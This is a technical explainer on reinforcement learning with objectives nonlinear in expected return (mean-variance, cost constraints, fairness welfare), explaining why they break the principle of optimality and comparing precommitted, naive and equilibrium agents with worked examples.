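# Reinforcement learning with objectives that are nonlinear in expected return

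## Why the best plan can stop being best halfway through

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns how to act from numerical rewards. In the standard form of the problem, it maximises the average of its total reward. Many goals do not fit this form. An investor may want a high average gain with little spread around it. The operator of a delivery robot may want speed, as long as the average number of collisions stays below a limit. A city that runs its traffic lights by algorithm may want no district to wait much longer than another. With such goals, which are nonlinear in the averages, a plan that is best at the start can stop being best partway through, even though the goal is the same and nothing has happened that the agent did not allow for. The standard form does not have this problem. Economists, who encountered it first, call it time inconsistency.

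### Why the standard problem is free of it

The agent's situation is usually modeled as a Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in some state $s$, the agent takes an action $a$ and receives a reward $r(s,a)$, and the environment moves to a new state $s'$ with probabilities that depend only on $s$ and $a$. A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, an action or a probability for each action. An episode is one run from start to end, and the return $G$ is the sum of its rewards. Later rewards often count for less, in which case a reward $t$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is a little below 1. Even under a fixed policy, $G$ varies by chance between episodes. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the average return of an agent that starts in $s$ and follows the policy $\pi$.

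Write $V^*(s)$ for the highest value that any policy achieves from $s$. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \left\{ r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V^*(s')] \right\}$$

The best action maximizes the immediate reward plus the (discounted) average value of the next state. Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, stress that this is more than a formula. It also means that a policy that is optimal from the start is optimal from every state the agent can reach under it, a property called the principle of optimality. Most of the field's methods rely on this property. It lets a planner settle the last decision first and work backwards, and it lets a learning algorithm compare the actions at one state regardless of how the agent got there or what might have happened elsewhere.

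The word "principle" suggests an axiom. Denardo, whose wording of it Chong and colleagues quote, thought the name misleading for that reason, since the property is a consequence of more primitive things. In the standard problem the primitive thing is a plain fact about averages: the average of the branch averages, each weighted by its probability, is the overall average. If $Y$ is the state after the first step, then

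$$\mathbb{E}[G] = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{E}[G \mid Y]\big] = \sum_y P(Y=y)\,\mathbb{E}[G \mid Y=y].$$

Suppose a different action at $y$ raises the average return of the episodes that pass through $y$ by $\delta$. It then raises the average return over all episodes by $P(Y=y)\,\delta$. This gain doesn't depend on the other branches, so the action at $y$ that is best when planning from the start is still best when the agent reaches $y$.

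### The part of the variance that only the starting self counts

Variance does not behave like this. It obeys a different identity, the law of total variance:

$$\mathrm{Var}(G) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(G \mid Y)\big] + \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[G \mid Y]\big)$$

The first term is the average spread within the branches, and the second is the spread between the branches' averages. Economists often treat an agent at different moments as a series of selves. Here, the self at the start must consider both terms. The self that arrives at $y$ already knows which branch it is on, so the between-branch term is zero and only the spread within its own branch remains. An action at $y$ that moves this branch's average away from the others therefore adds spread that counts against the action for the starting self but not for the later one.

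*Who Are I* (He and Zhou, 2021) gives a coin-toss example in which the effect is large. An agent minimizes the variance of its final payoff. After heads, it chooses between an even gamble on \$0 or \$200 and an even gamble on \$50 or \$150. After tails, it chooses between an even gamble on \$0 or \$200 and one on \$1,050 or \$1,150. Before the toss, the best plan is to take the narrow gamble after heads and the wide one after tails. Both average \$100, so the variance between the branches is zero and the total variance is 6,250. Planning to take the narrow gamble in both cases would raise the total to 252,500, nearly all of it from the gap between an average of \$100 and an average of \$1,100. Once the coin lands on tails, that gap no longer matters, and the agent prefers the narrow gamble because its variance is 2,500 rather than 10,000. The narrow gamble also pays \$1,000 more on average.

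In a longer problem, the same arithmetic can give an agent a reason to lose reward on purpose. Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011), in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, observe that an agent with unexpectedly large early rewards may seek losses afterwards to bring its total back towards the average. Basak and Chabakauri (2010) solved the portfolio version of the problem in *Dynamic mean-variance asset allocation*. They again use the law of total variance to explain why an investor has a reason to leave the original plan, and *Time-Consistent Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection in Discrete and Continuous Time* (2012) repeats their explanation.

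### Three objectives and their common feature

Mean minus variance, $\mathbb{E}[G] - \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(G)$, is the best-known objective with this defect. Here $\lambda$ sets the penalty on variance. Because $\mathrm{Var}(G) = \mathbb{E}[G^2] - (\mathbb{E}[G])^2$, the objective combines the averages of $G$ and $G^2$ and squares the average of $G$.

A limit on an expected cost has the same effect, even when the objective doesn't involve variance. Chong and colleagues discuss an example by Haviv in which the agent maximises its average reward per step but may spend at most 12.5% of its time, on average, in "bad" states. The process first moves, with equal probability, either to a region where the agent has no choices and spends 20% of its time in bad states, or to a state $y$. At $y$, action $a$ leads to a region that pays \$10 a step, and action $b$ leads to one that pays \$20 a step but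 puts the agent in bad states 10% of the time. Choosing $b$ breaks the limit when the average is taken from the start, since half of 20% plus half of 10% is 15%. But once the agent is at $y$, only the 10% counts, so $b$ is within the limit and pays twice as much as $a$. An agent that follows the optimal policy from the start therefore takes $a$, but one that re-optimises at $y$ switches to $b$.

Fairness is the third case. Several people each have their own return, and the agent maximises a function of their expected returns that rewards balance. One such function is Nash welfare, the product of the expected returns. *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2022) writes it in an equivalent form, as the sum of their logarithms. Another is the generalised Gini function, which sorts the returns from lowest to highest and gives the lowest the largest weight. With Nash welfare, the best plan can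 change partway through. Suppose a coin toss decides between two situations. After heads, Ann receives 4 units and Ben receives nothing. After tails, the agent divides 4 units between them. Before the toss, the best plan is to give Ben all 4 units after tails, because each person then expects 2 and the product is 4. An even split after tails would give Ann an expected 3 and Ben 1, for a product of 3. But if the agent recalculates after tails, giving Ben everything has a product of 0 and an even split has a product of 4. The agent now prefers to share because the new calculation leaves out the heads branch, for which the original plan compensated Ben.

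Nonlinearity alone does not make the best plan stop being best halfway through. If the objective is an increasing function of a single expected return from a single starting state, such as $\log \mathbb{E}[G]$, then whichever policy has the highest $\mathbb{E}[G]$ also has the highest $\log \mathbb{E}[G]$. The optimal policies are the same as for $\mathbb{E}[G]$ itself, and the principle of optimality still holds. This does require the function to be increasing. An agent whose goal is an average of exactly 10 would plan to overshoot in one branch to make up for a shortfall in another, but once it knew its branch, it would do better by its goal to aim for 10 from there. For increasing functions, the problem arises only with at least two expectations, where raising one can lower the other.

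The reason is easiest to see with a smooth function $u(v_1, v_2)$ of two expected returns. A small change at $y$ that alters the two returns there by $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ is worth, up to the probability of reaching $y$,

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial v_1}\,\delta_1 + \frac{\partial u}{\partial v_2}\,\delta_2.$$

If $u$ is a weighted sum, the two derivatives are constants, so every self uses the same exchange rate between the two returns and the best plan stays best. Otherwise the exchange rate depends on the levels $v_1$ and $v_2$, which include returns from branches the agent may never enter. With the logarithms of Nash welfare, the weights are $1/v_1$ and $1/v_2$. The 4 units Ann would get after heads reduce the weight the starting self puts on an extra unit for her, but the self that has seen tails no longer counts them.

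### Utility of averages or average of utilities

A designer with a nonlinear utility function has to decide whether to apply it before or after averaging over episodes. Applying it to the average returns gives $u(\mathbb{E}[G])$, where $G$ may be a list of several returns. The literature calls this scalarised expected return (SER). Applying it to each episode and averaging the results gives $\mathbb{E}[u(G)]$, known as expected scalarised return (ESR). The two are equal when $u$ is linear, but when it is nonlinear they can favour very different policies.

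*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) has an example in which the utility is the product of two returns. One policy gives each objective an expected return of $1.5\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, but the product is zero in every episode. A second policy gives each objective only $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. The first policy is better if the utility is applied to the expected returns, but the second is better if the utility is calculated for each episode and then averaged.

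Whether to apply the utility function before or after taking the expectation depends on whether the user cares about the average of many outcomes or the result of a single one. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, give the example of a company that processes many videos a day and cares about average power use, throughput and latency, so the utility of expected returns is a natural objective. A patient who will undergo a treatment only once won't experience the average outcome and should prefer the expected utility of returns. According to *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021), the utility of expected returns is the more common choice in multi-objective reinforcement learning, while the expected utility of returns is more common in game theory.

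The two orders differ greatly in time consistency. Even when $u$ is nonlinear, the expected utility of returns is an average of one number per episode, and a small change to the model makes maximising it an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The change is to add the reward collected so far, $w$, to the agent's state, giving an augmented state $(s, w)$, and to make the reward at each step the resulting increase in utility, $u(w + r) - u(w)$. Over an episode these increases add up to $u(G) - u(0)$, so an agent that maximises their expected sum maximises $\mathbb{E}[u(G)]$. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this construction for fairness functions of whole-episode returns, with one running total per person. The Bellman equation holds on the augmented states, and the plan that is best at the start stays best, provided that the agent keeps counting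 the reward it has already collected. The drawback is a larger state space, although Mannor and Tsitsiklis note that a few utility functions, including the exponential, don't require one.

The same method, keeping a record of past rewards, does not work for the utility of expected returns. In the case of Ann and Ben, both have received nothing when the agent divides the 4 units, so the record would be the same whether or not a heads branch had ever existed. The agent lacks information about the episodes it is *not* in. Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2024) write in *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* that to act correctly on one trajectory, the agent must take into account the returns on every other trajectory and the probability of each. For a variance objective, however, Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz restored the Bellman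 equation by making the "state" a probability distribution over states. *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2025) credits them with a time-consistent model but calls the resulting computation intractable.

### Tail risk, distorted odds and impatience

Some objectives have the same defect without containing an explicit function of averages. One is CVaR (conditional value at risk), the average return over a given worst fraction of episodes, such as the worst tenth. Measured from the start, that worst tenth may consist entirely of episodes that pass through one disastrous state. The agent's actions in a safer state $y$ then don't affect the score, as long as the returns there stay above the cut-off. If the agent re-evaluates at $y$, it considers only the episodes that continue from $y$. These have their own worst tenth, so the agent starts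 to guard against outcomes it previously ignored.

A plan can also stop being best for people who overweight small probabilities. He and Zhou describe an example from Barberis in which a gambler may play up to ten even bets of \$1. The gambler overweights the 1 in 1,024 chance of winning all ten, and so plans to play the tenth bet after nine wins. After nine wins, the chance is 1 in 2, which the gambler no longer overweights, so the tenth bet may no longer look attractive.

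Impatience is the oldest example. *Equilibrium for regular-singular control under mean-variance criterion* (2026) lists non-exponential discounting, along with mean-variance objectives and distorted probabilities, as a source of time inconsistency. Non-exponential discounting can cause it even when nothing is random. Suppose a person gives a reward $t$ days away the weight $1/(1+2t)$. One apple today is worth 1 and two apples tomorrow are worth 2/3, so the person takes the one apple. One apple in 365 days is worth 1/731 and two apples in 366 days are worth 2/733, so the person plans to wait for two. A year later, the choice is again between one apple today and two tomorrow, and the person takes the one. Exponential weights $\gamma^t$ avoid this because the ratio between the weights of consecutive days is always $\gamma$, however far off the days are.

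Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, proved that in his model only discounting at a constant rate ensures that the original plan stays best. His proof assumes that a reward's weight depends on its distance from the present, so the discount function's starting date moves forward as time passes. If the starting date is fixed, other kinds of discounting can also keep the original plan best. For example, Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, derive hyperbolic weights from an unknown but constant risk that the reward will disappear. An agent that has waited a year without losing the reward has evidence that the risk is small, and it updates its weights accordingly. Every later evaluation is then the original one divided by a constant, so the original plan stays best, and a version of the Bellman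 equation still holds.

Lesmana and Pun (2021), in *A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems*, combine both mechanisms in one reinforcement learning criterion. Unlike the standard criterion, theirs allows rewards to depend on the time and state from which the agent evaluates them, so it can include discounting measured from the current moment. It also allows the score to include a nonlinear function of an expected final state, so it can account for variance.

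### Three agents in one small problem

Strotz studied a person who spreads a fixed stock of consumption over time, and left out risk because he thought it would only clutter the analysis. But his account of how people respond to a conflict with their later selves does not depend on the source of the conflict, and the literature on variance has adopted all of it. A person who fails to notice the conflict, and follows whichever plan looks best at the moment, is a "spendthrift". Someone who notices it can precommit by removing future options or attaching penalties to them. Strotz mentions Christmas savings clubs, and his own choice to have a nine-month salary paid out over twelve. A person who cannot precommit can use consistent planning, which means trying "to find the best plan among those that he will actually follow". According to *Variance strikes back* (2025), Pollak and then Peleg and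 Yaari developed this last idea into a game between an agent's successive selves.

For a learning agent, the three responses correspond to three policies. The precommitted policy is the one that scores best from the starting state, and the agent follows it even if a later re-evaluation favours a different one. The naive policy results when the agent re-optimises at every step, each time wrongly expecting to follow its new plan to the end. Under an equilibrium policy, the agent cannot gain at any step by changing only its current action, given what it will do at later steps.

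The best plan can stop being best halfway through even in a problem with only two decisions. Suppose the objective is $\mathbb{E}[G] - 4\,\mathrm{Var}(G)$. At the start, the agent chooses between Safe, which gives a certain return of 1.8, and Enter. After Enter, the episode ends with a return of 2 with probability 1/2. Otherwise it continues to a state $y$, where the agent chooses between $a$, which gives a certain return of 2, and $b$, which gives a certain return of 3. The three possible plans, judged from the start, compare as follows.

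| Plan | Average return | Variance | Score from the start | Agent that ends up with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter, then $a$ | 2 | 0 | 2 | Precommitted |
| Safe | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 | Equilibrium |
| Enter, then $b$ | 2.5 | 0.25 | 1.5 | Naive |

The precommitted agent follows the plan in the top row: it enters, and takes $a$ if it reaches $y$. Switching to $b$ would raise the average return by 0.5, but one branch would then return 2 and the other 3. This difference between the branches accounts for all of the resulting variance of 0.25, which carries a penalty of 1. Randomising does not help either, because a mixture of plans has at least as much variance as the average variance of the plans in it.

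The naive agent makes the same calculation at the start and enters with the same intention. At $y$ it calculates again. Both actions now have certain outcomes, so neither has any variance, and the agent takes $b$ because it scores 3 and the other action scores 2. Over many episodes, the agent therefore carries out the policy "Enter, then $b$", which it would have ranked last at the start.

The equilibrium agent reasons backward: its later self at $y$ will take $b$, so it rules out "Enter, then $a$". It then compares Safe, with a value of 1.8, to Enter followed by $b$, with a value of 1.5, and chooses Safe.

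A record of past reward would change none of this, because the agent at $y$ already knows it has collected nothing. The conflict would not arise if the agent maximised an expected utility, because the average of $u(2)$ and $u(3)$ exceeds $u(2)$ for any increasing $u$, so the starting self would also want $b$. The conflict also depends on how strongly the agent dislikes variance. With a general weight $\lambda$ in place of 4, "Enter, then $b$" scores $2.5 - 0.25\lambda$. Below $\lambda = 2$, that is the best plan from the start and all three agents follow it. Between 2 and 2.8, the starting self would prefer $a$ at $y$, but an equilibrium agent that foresees $b$ still does better to enter than to take Safe. The three agents all behave differently only above 2.8. A time-inconsistent objective may therefore cause a reversal, but in many problems it will not.

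Each agent does something that can seem unreasonable. At $y$, the precommitted agent could take a certain 3 but takes a certain 2, to match the return on a branch that can no longer occur. The equilibrium agent turns down a gamble that pays at least 2 and accepts 1.8. This choice comes from the objective, mean minus four times variance, which also ranks a certain 1.8 above an even chance of 2 or 3 in a one-step problem. The naive agent acts on a wrong prediction of its own behaviour and gets the lowest score by the standard it started with. But it has the highest average return of the three, 2.5, and never receives less than either of the others.

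Chen and Zhou (2022), in *Naïve Markowitz Policies*, think it is meaningless to rank these agents by rationality because there is no uniform criterion for doing so, and He and Zhou take much the same view. Scoring them by the starting self's objective would favour precommitment by definition, and that is only one possible criterion. Foresight can also leave people worse off. He and Zhou cite work by O'Donoghue and Rabin on people who must decide when to take an immediate reward. Those who correctly predict their own impatience tend to act too early and end up with less long-run utility than those who do not predict it.

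## Keeping to the first plan under constraints and fairness goals

Scoring agents by the starting self's objective favours the precommitted agent by definition, but a designer often has a good reason to score them that way. Suppose an operator runs Haviv's problem, with its 12.5% limit on time in bad states, on a fleet of 1,000 robots. About 500 of them enter the region where they have no choices and spend 20% of their time in bad states. The other 500 arrive at $y$. If they all take action $b$, they spend 10% of their time in bad states, and the fleet as a whole spends 15% there, which breaks the limit. Each robot at $y$ is under 12.5% on its own, but the operator set the limit for the whole fleet, including the 500 robots in the other region.

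The case for precommitment is strongest here because the designer picks a policy once and then lives with its averages over all episodes, so the best policy is the one with the best averages. An agent that re-optimises partway through an episode improves the score of its own branch at the expense of the overall score, which is what the designer cares about. Commitment is also easier for software than for people. Strotz's savers needed Christmas clubs to bind themselves, whereas a designer can fix the policy before deployment and leave out any re-planning code.

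Finding the policy that is best as judged at the start is also easier than the failure of the Bellman equation suggests, as long as the objective depends only on expected returns and expected costs.

### Policies as points in a polytope

The method describes a policy by how often the agent ends up taking each action in each state. This is the policy's occupancy measure:

$$d_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,P(s_t = s,\ a_t = a)$$

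Later visits count for less, as later rewards do, and the factor $1-\gamma$ makes the entries sum to 1. The expected return is then

$$\mathbb{E}[G] = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,d_\pi(s,a),$$

which is linear in $d_\pi$. The same holds for any expected cost, and for the expected return of each person in a fairness problem.

An arbitrary table of frequencies need not belong to any policy, since an agent can't be in a state more often than it gets there. Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, characterise the achievable tables by the condition that $d \ge 0$ and, for every state $s$,

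$$\sum_a d(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mu(s) + \gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s \mid s',a')\,d(s',a'),$$

where $\mu(s)$ is the probability of starting in $s$. The left side is the frequency of being in $s$. The right side adds up the ways of getting there, by starting in $s$ or by arriving from another state. Any table that satisfies these equations belongs to a policy, and dividing by the row total recovers it: $\pi(a \mid s) = d(s,a)/\sum_{a'}d(s,a')$. In states that the agent never visits, the choice of action makes no difference.

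Since all these conditions are linear, the achievable occupancy measures form a convex polytope, a flat-sided shape that contains the straight line between any two of its points. Its corners are the occupancy measures of deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) note in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* that every other achievable point is a weighted average of these corners. If an agent tosses a coin at the start of each episode to choose between two policies, its occupancy measure is halfway between theirs. Some single policy that randomises its actions during the episode has the same occupancy measure, and therefore the same expected returns. The return may vary more under one method than the other, because the occupancy measure does not record which visits fall in the same episode.

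### The linear program for an expected cost

Let $c(s,a)$ be the cost of an action, such as 1 for each step in a bad state, and let $B$ be the limit on its discounted average per step. The best policy from the start solves

$$\max_{d}\ \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,d(s,a) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{s,a} c(s,a)\,d(s,a) \le B$$

together with the conditions for achievability. The objective and all the constraints are linear, so this is a linear program, a kind of problem that standard software solves efficiently.

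Without the cost limit, at least one corner of the polytope is optimal, which is why an ordinary reinforcement learning problem has a deterministic optimal policy. The limit cuts off part of the polytope, so the best remaining point may lie on the cut, partway along an edge between two of the original corners. Such a point is a mixture of two deterministic policies. If a linear program has an optimal solution, it has one with no more non-zero variables than constraints, not counting the non-negativity constraints. Here the constraints are one equation per state and the cost limit. Each state that the agent visits needs at least one non-zero $d(s,a)$, which leaves at most one extra non-zero variable, so with a single cost limit the agent needs to randomise in at most one state.

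With Haviv's numbers, the agent can meet the limit only by always taking action $a$. But suppose that $a$ led to a region with no bad states, still at \$10 a step. An agent that takes $b$ with probability $q$ would then spend $0.1 + 0.05q$ of its time in bad states, judged from the start, and earn $5 + 5q$ dollars a step. The limit of 0.125 allows $q$ up to $1/2$, which earns \$7.50 a step. Always taking $a$ earns only \$5, and always taking $b$ breaks the limit.

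The limit also has a price. Chong and colleagues show that a policy is optimal if it stays within the limit and, for some price $\mu \ge 0$, is optimal for the ordinary reward $r - \mu c$. The price must be zero if the policy leaves part of the limit unused. In the altered example, the price is \$100 for each step in a bad state. Action $b$ then pays \$20 minus 10% of \$100, which is \$10, the same as $a$. This tie is what makes mixing the two acceptable, and it also means that the price alone can't tell the agent how often to take each. (Many learning algorithms search for the price by trial and error, and whether they end up with the right mixture is a separate question.)

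For the reward penalized by the Lagrange multiplier, a Bellman equation holds at every state that the optimal policy can reach. An agent that kept the multiplier calculated at the start would therefore have no reason to leave the plan. The conflict arises when the agent recalculates the multiplier at $y$. With the full 12.5% available for that branch alone, it can take $b$ without reaching the limit, so the multiplier is zero and $b$ is clearly better.

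### Haviv's complaint about the unreachable branch

Haviv published his example in 1996 to criticize limits of this kind. An agent at $y$ will never enter the region with 20% bad states, yet that region is the only reason it may not take $b$. Haviv accepted that $b$ breaks the limit, but concluded that the limit was badly written, because intuitively the agent should take $b$.

Chong and colleagues question whether the rest of an optimal plan must be optimal for the *same* problem. Half of all episodes use 20%, so the allowance $x$ that remains at $y$ satisfies

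$$0.5 \times 0.20 + 0.5\,x = 0.125,$$

which gives $x = 0.05$. The other branch has "spent" 0.075 of the original allowance. Action $b$ needs 0.1, so only $a$ fits. They prove the general version: a policy that meets their price conditions from the start is also optimal at each state it can reach, provided that the limit there is the remaining allowance. A form of the principle of optimality survives, with a limit that changes along the way.

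Chong and colleagues doubt that this would satisfy Haviv, and they give an example in which the bookkeeping produces a strange result. A person has a small chance of winning the lottery and wants the expected share of time spent broke to be at most 30%. Without a win, the person would be broke 40% of the time after buying a yacht and 20% of the time otherwise. A winner can choose to squander the money. If the chance of winning is 1% and losers don't buy the yacht, the winner's remaining allowance solves $0.99 \times 0.20 + 0.01\,x = 0.30$, which gives $x = 10.2$, or 1,020% of the time. Nobody can be broke more than 100% of the time, so the limit no longer restrains the winner. Considering only plans without randomising, Chong and colleagues find that squandering is optimal whenever the chance of winning is below 1 in 11.

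Haviv's remedy was to require the limit to hold in every episode. This stops the lottery winner from squandering the money, but in Haviv's own example it rules out every policy, because half of the episodes spend 20% of their time in bad states whatever the agent does. Chong and colleagues propose separate limits for only the regions that the agent's choices can affect. At $y$ the agent may then take $b$, as Haviv wanted. But separate limits change the objective and would leave the fleet operator with 15%.

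Much depends on whether the other branch happens to anyone. In the fleet it happens to other robots, so the remaining allowance of 5% is calculated from real outcomes. A person saving for retirement has only one life, and nobody lives the 99 losing lives that allow the winner such a high chance of going broke. Here Haviv's complaint seems right to me only in the sense that the saver wrote down the wrong goal. The saver fears being broke, and an average over imaginary lives expresses that fear poorly.

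An agent can also track its remaining allowance as part of an augmented state. Carpentier, Chancelier and De Lara (2022) do this in *Time Consistency for Multistage Stochastic Optimization Problems under Constraints in Expectation* for a limit on an expected quantity at the final step. Before each chance event, the agent decides how its allowance will change with each outcome, and the changes must average zero. In Haviv's problem, the allowance starts at 0.125 and moves to 0.20 in one branch and 0.05 in the other. At the end, the limited quantity itself, rather than its expectation, must be within the agent's remaining allowance. Dynamic programming works again on the pair of state and allowance, and the solution is optimal for every starting state and every starting limit.

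Chow and Pavone (2015), in *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control*, use a similar construction for a wider class of risk limits. They consider time consistency essential to rational decisions, and object that a plan whose risk is assessed only at the start can break its own limit when the risk is reassessed later. Their agent avoids this by reassessing risk against the allowance it has carried forward. Unlike a record of past rewards, the allowance reflects what the plan has set aside for the branch not taken. The agent is consistent, but it still takes $a$ at $y$, so Haviv's complaint still applies.

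### What makes a welfare function fair

A fairness goal replaces the single expected return with a welfare function $W(v_1,\dots,v_n)$ of several people's expected returns. Weng (2019), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, starts from principles that economists use. People who are alike in the relevant respects should count equally, so swapping two people's returns must leave $W$ unchanged. $W$ should rise when some return moves from a better-off person to a worse-off one without reversing their order (the Pigou–Dalton principle), and also when one person gains and nobody loses. A welfare function based only on the worst-off person's return violates the last two principles, because changes above the minimum don't affect it.

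The generalised Gini function passes all of them. In symbols, with sorted returns $v_1^\uparrow \le \dots \le v_n^\uparrow$, it is

$$G_w(v) = \sum_i w_i\,v_i^\uparrow, \qquad w_1 > w_2 > \dots > w_n > 0.$$

Nash welfare belongs to another family, which Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, describe as generalised means:

$$W_p(v) = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i v_i^p\right)^{1/p}$$

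At $p=1$ this is the ordinary average. As $p$ approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, or Nash welfare, which ranks expected returns as their product does, and as $p$ goes to $-\infty$ it becomes the minimum. Returns of 10 and 0 have a higher ordinary average than returns of 4 and 4, but lower Nash welfare. Multiplying one person's rewards by a positive constant never changes which policy maximizes Nash welfare, so the designer does not have to put different people's rewards on a common scale.

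Weng tried the Gini function on a simulated road junction with eight lanes. A standard learning algorithm that minimised the average wait got it to 420.72 time steps, over 20 runs. A version adapted to the Gini function had an average wait of 427.05, about 1.5% longer, but spread the waiting much more evenly across the lanes. That is a small increase for the gain in fairness, though the result comes from one junction and an algorithm that optimises the function only approximately.

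### Fairness as a game over rewards

The Gini function and the geometric mean are both concave, meaning that the welfare of an average of two outcomes is at least the average of their welfares. The Gini function gives larger weights to smaller returns, which produces the lowest weighted sum of any assignment of the weights, so $G_w$ is the minimum of a set of linear functions and therefore concave. Expected returns are linear in the occupancy measure, so a concave welfare function of them is concave in $d$. Maximising it over the polytope is a convex program, so a policy is globally optimal if no small change to $d$ improves it.

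An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can't solve this program directly, because it needs a reward function and sometimes no fixed reward leads it to the solution. Suppose an agent has one indivisible good to give to Robbie or Bobbie, and welfare is the product of their expected shares. Giving the good to either one yields welfare of $1 \times 0 = 0$, while tossing a fair coin yields $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. If a fixed reward is higher for one person's share, the agent gives that person the good. If the reward is the same for both shares, the agent is indifferent between all three options, so no fixed reward makes the coin toss strictly best. Zahavy and colleagues prove the general point in the same way, by showing that some convex problems have no deterministic optimal policy, although every fixed reward has one.

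Their solution is to let the reward change during training. Write the goal as minimising a convex cost $f(d)$, such as the negative of welfare. A convex function is the upper envelope of its tangent planes, which in symbols is

$$f(d) = \max_{\lambda}\left\{\lambda\cdot d - f^*(\lambda)\right\}, \qquad f^*(\lambda) = \max_{x}\left\{\lambda\cdot x - f(x)\right\}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the slope of a plane and $f^*$ sets its height. Minimising $f$ over policies therefore becomes a game in which one player chooses $\lambda$ to maximise the cost and the other chooses a policy to minimise it. For a given $\lambda$, the second player faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with reward $-\lambda$. A simple rule for the first player is to use the slope of $f$ at the average occupancy measure of all the policies so far. For the logarithmic form of Nash welfare, a unit of return for person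 $i$ then earns a reward of $1/\bar v_i$, where $\bar v_i$ is that person's average expected return so far, so the reward is larger for serving people who have received little.

With Robbie and Bobbie, the first policy might give the good to Robbie. The next reward then puts overwhelming weight on Bobbie, so the second policy gives the good to Bobbie. The average shares are now equal, and the third policy could give the good to either of them. If it goes to Robbie, the average shares are 2/3 and 1/3, the rewards become 1.5 and 3, and the next policy gives the good to Bobbie again. The policies never converge, and each scores 0, but their average approaches an even split, which scores 0.25.

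Zahavy and colleagues prove that this happens in general. A player's regret is how much worse it has done per round than the best fixed choice in hindsight. If both players' regrets shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$ over $K$ rounds, the welfare of the averaged policy comes within order $1/\sqrt{K}$ of the optimum. The constrained problem is a special case in which the first player sets the penalty per unit of cost.

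Training thus produces a mixture of policies. In *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Lin, Magd and Vaswani, 2026), the agent draws one of the $K$ policies at random and follows it. The paper extends the guarantees to problems with very many states, assuming that known features describe how the states change. Its more efficient algorithm needs a number of episodes proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$ to come within $\epsilon$ of the optimum, apart from an error that depends on the class of policies. Halving $\epsilon$ therefore takes about four times as many episodes, as in comparable standard problems. Neural networks have no such guarantee. Milosevic and Scherf (2025) point out in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* that the relation between a network's parameters and the occupancy measure is far from convex, so an algorithm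 that adjusts the parameters can get stuck short of the optimum even when the problem is convex in $d$.

### After the coin has landed

Tossing the coin has the highest welfare at the start, but the agent has to toss first and hand over the good afterwards. If the coin comes up for Bobbie and the agent recalculates, giving Bobbie the good has a welfare of $0 \times 1 = 0$, while tossing again has a welfare of 0.25. The agent therefore tosses again, and the same reasoning applies to the next result. If tossing carries no penalty and there is no deadline, a naive agent never gives the good to anyone. The problem would disappear if the toss and the award were a single step, since the agent could not reconsider between them.

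The example goes back to Peter Diamond, who used it in 1967 against John Harsanyi's version of utilitarianism. Bradley and Stefánsson (2025) reconstruct the argument in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*. If it is equally good for Robbie or Bobbie to get the good, the coin toss leads to an equally good outcome whichever way it lands, so a theory that compares options outcome by outcome must rank tossing the coin and simply choosing a recipient equally. Many people nevertheless find the toss fairer, because it gives both a chance. Bradley and Stefánsson explain this preference by supposing that a 50% chance of getting the good is worth more than half as much as getting it for certain.

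They also identify the assumption that makes such a preference unstable, which they call consequentialism. They use the word in a narrower sense than it has in ethics, to mean that an agent's choice at any moment depends only on what can still happen. Once the coin has landed, such an agent chooses as if there had been no toss. A resolute agent rejects the assumption and carries out the plan it made before the toss, so it precommits without any external device to enforce the plan.

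Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, defended the resolute agent with a version of the case about a parent and two children. When Robbie loses a fair toss to Bobbie, the risk Robbie bore still counts, because Robbie had an even chance that an award to Bobbie by decree would not have given. *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences* (1990) reports the logical side of the defence, which answers critics who say that such agents contradict themselves over time and can be exploited. Machina replies that the critics assume consequentialism, which is a version over time of the principle that agents with non-expected utility preferences reject from the outset.

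That answer shows that the resolute agent's preferences are coherent, but not that people hold them. Trautmann and Wakker (2010), in *Process Fairness and Dynamic Consistency*, study this with a game in which a fair draw assigns a whole pie to one of two players. One player, the responder, can then reject the result, leaving both with nothing. A responder who loses the draw may well reject the result if they look only at the outcome, but accepts it if they also count the chance they had of winning. Trautmann and Wakker find clear evidence that people value a fair process before a draw, but afterwards people more often judge by the outcome. They therefore expected reversals to be common, although they knew of no study that had tested for them directly. They suggest that organisations can help by committing people in advance, for instance through contracts that cover both attractive and unattractive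 tasks.

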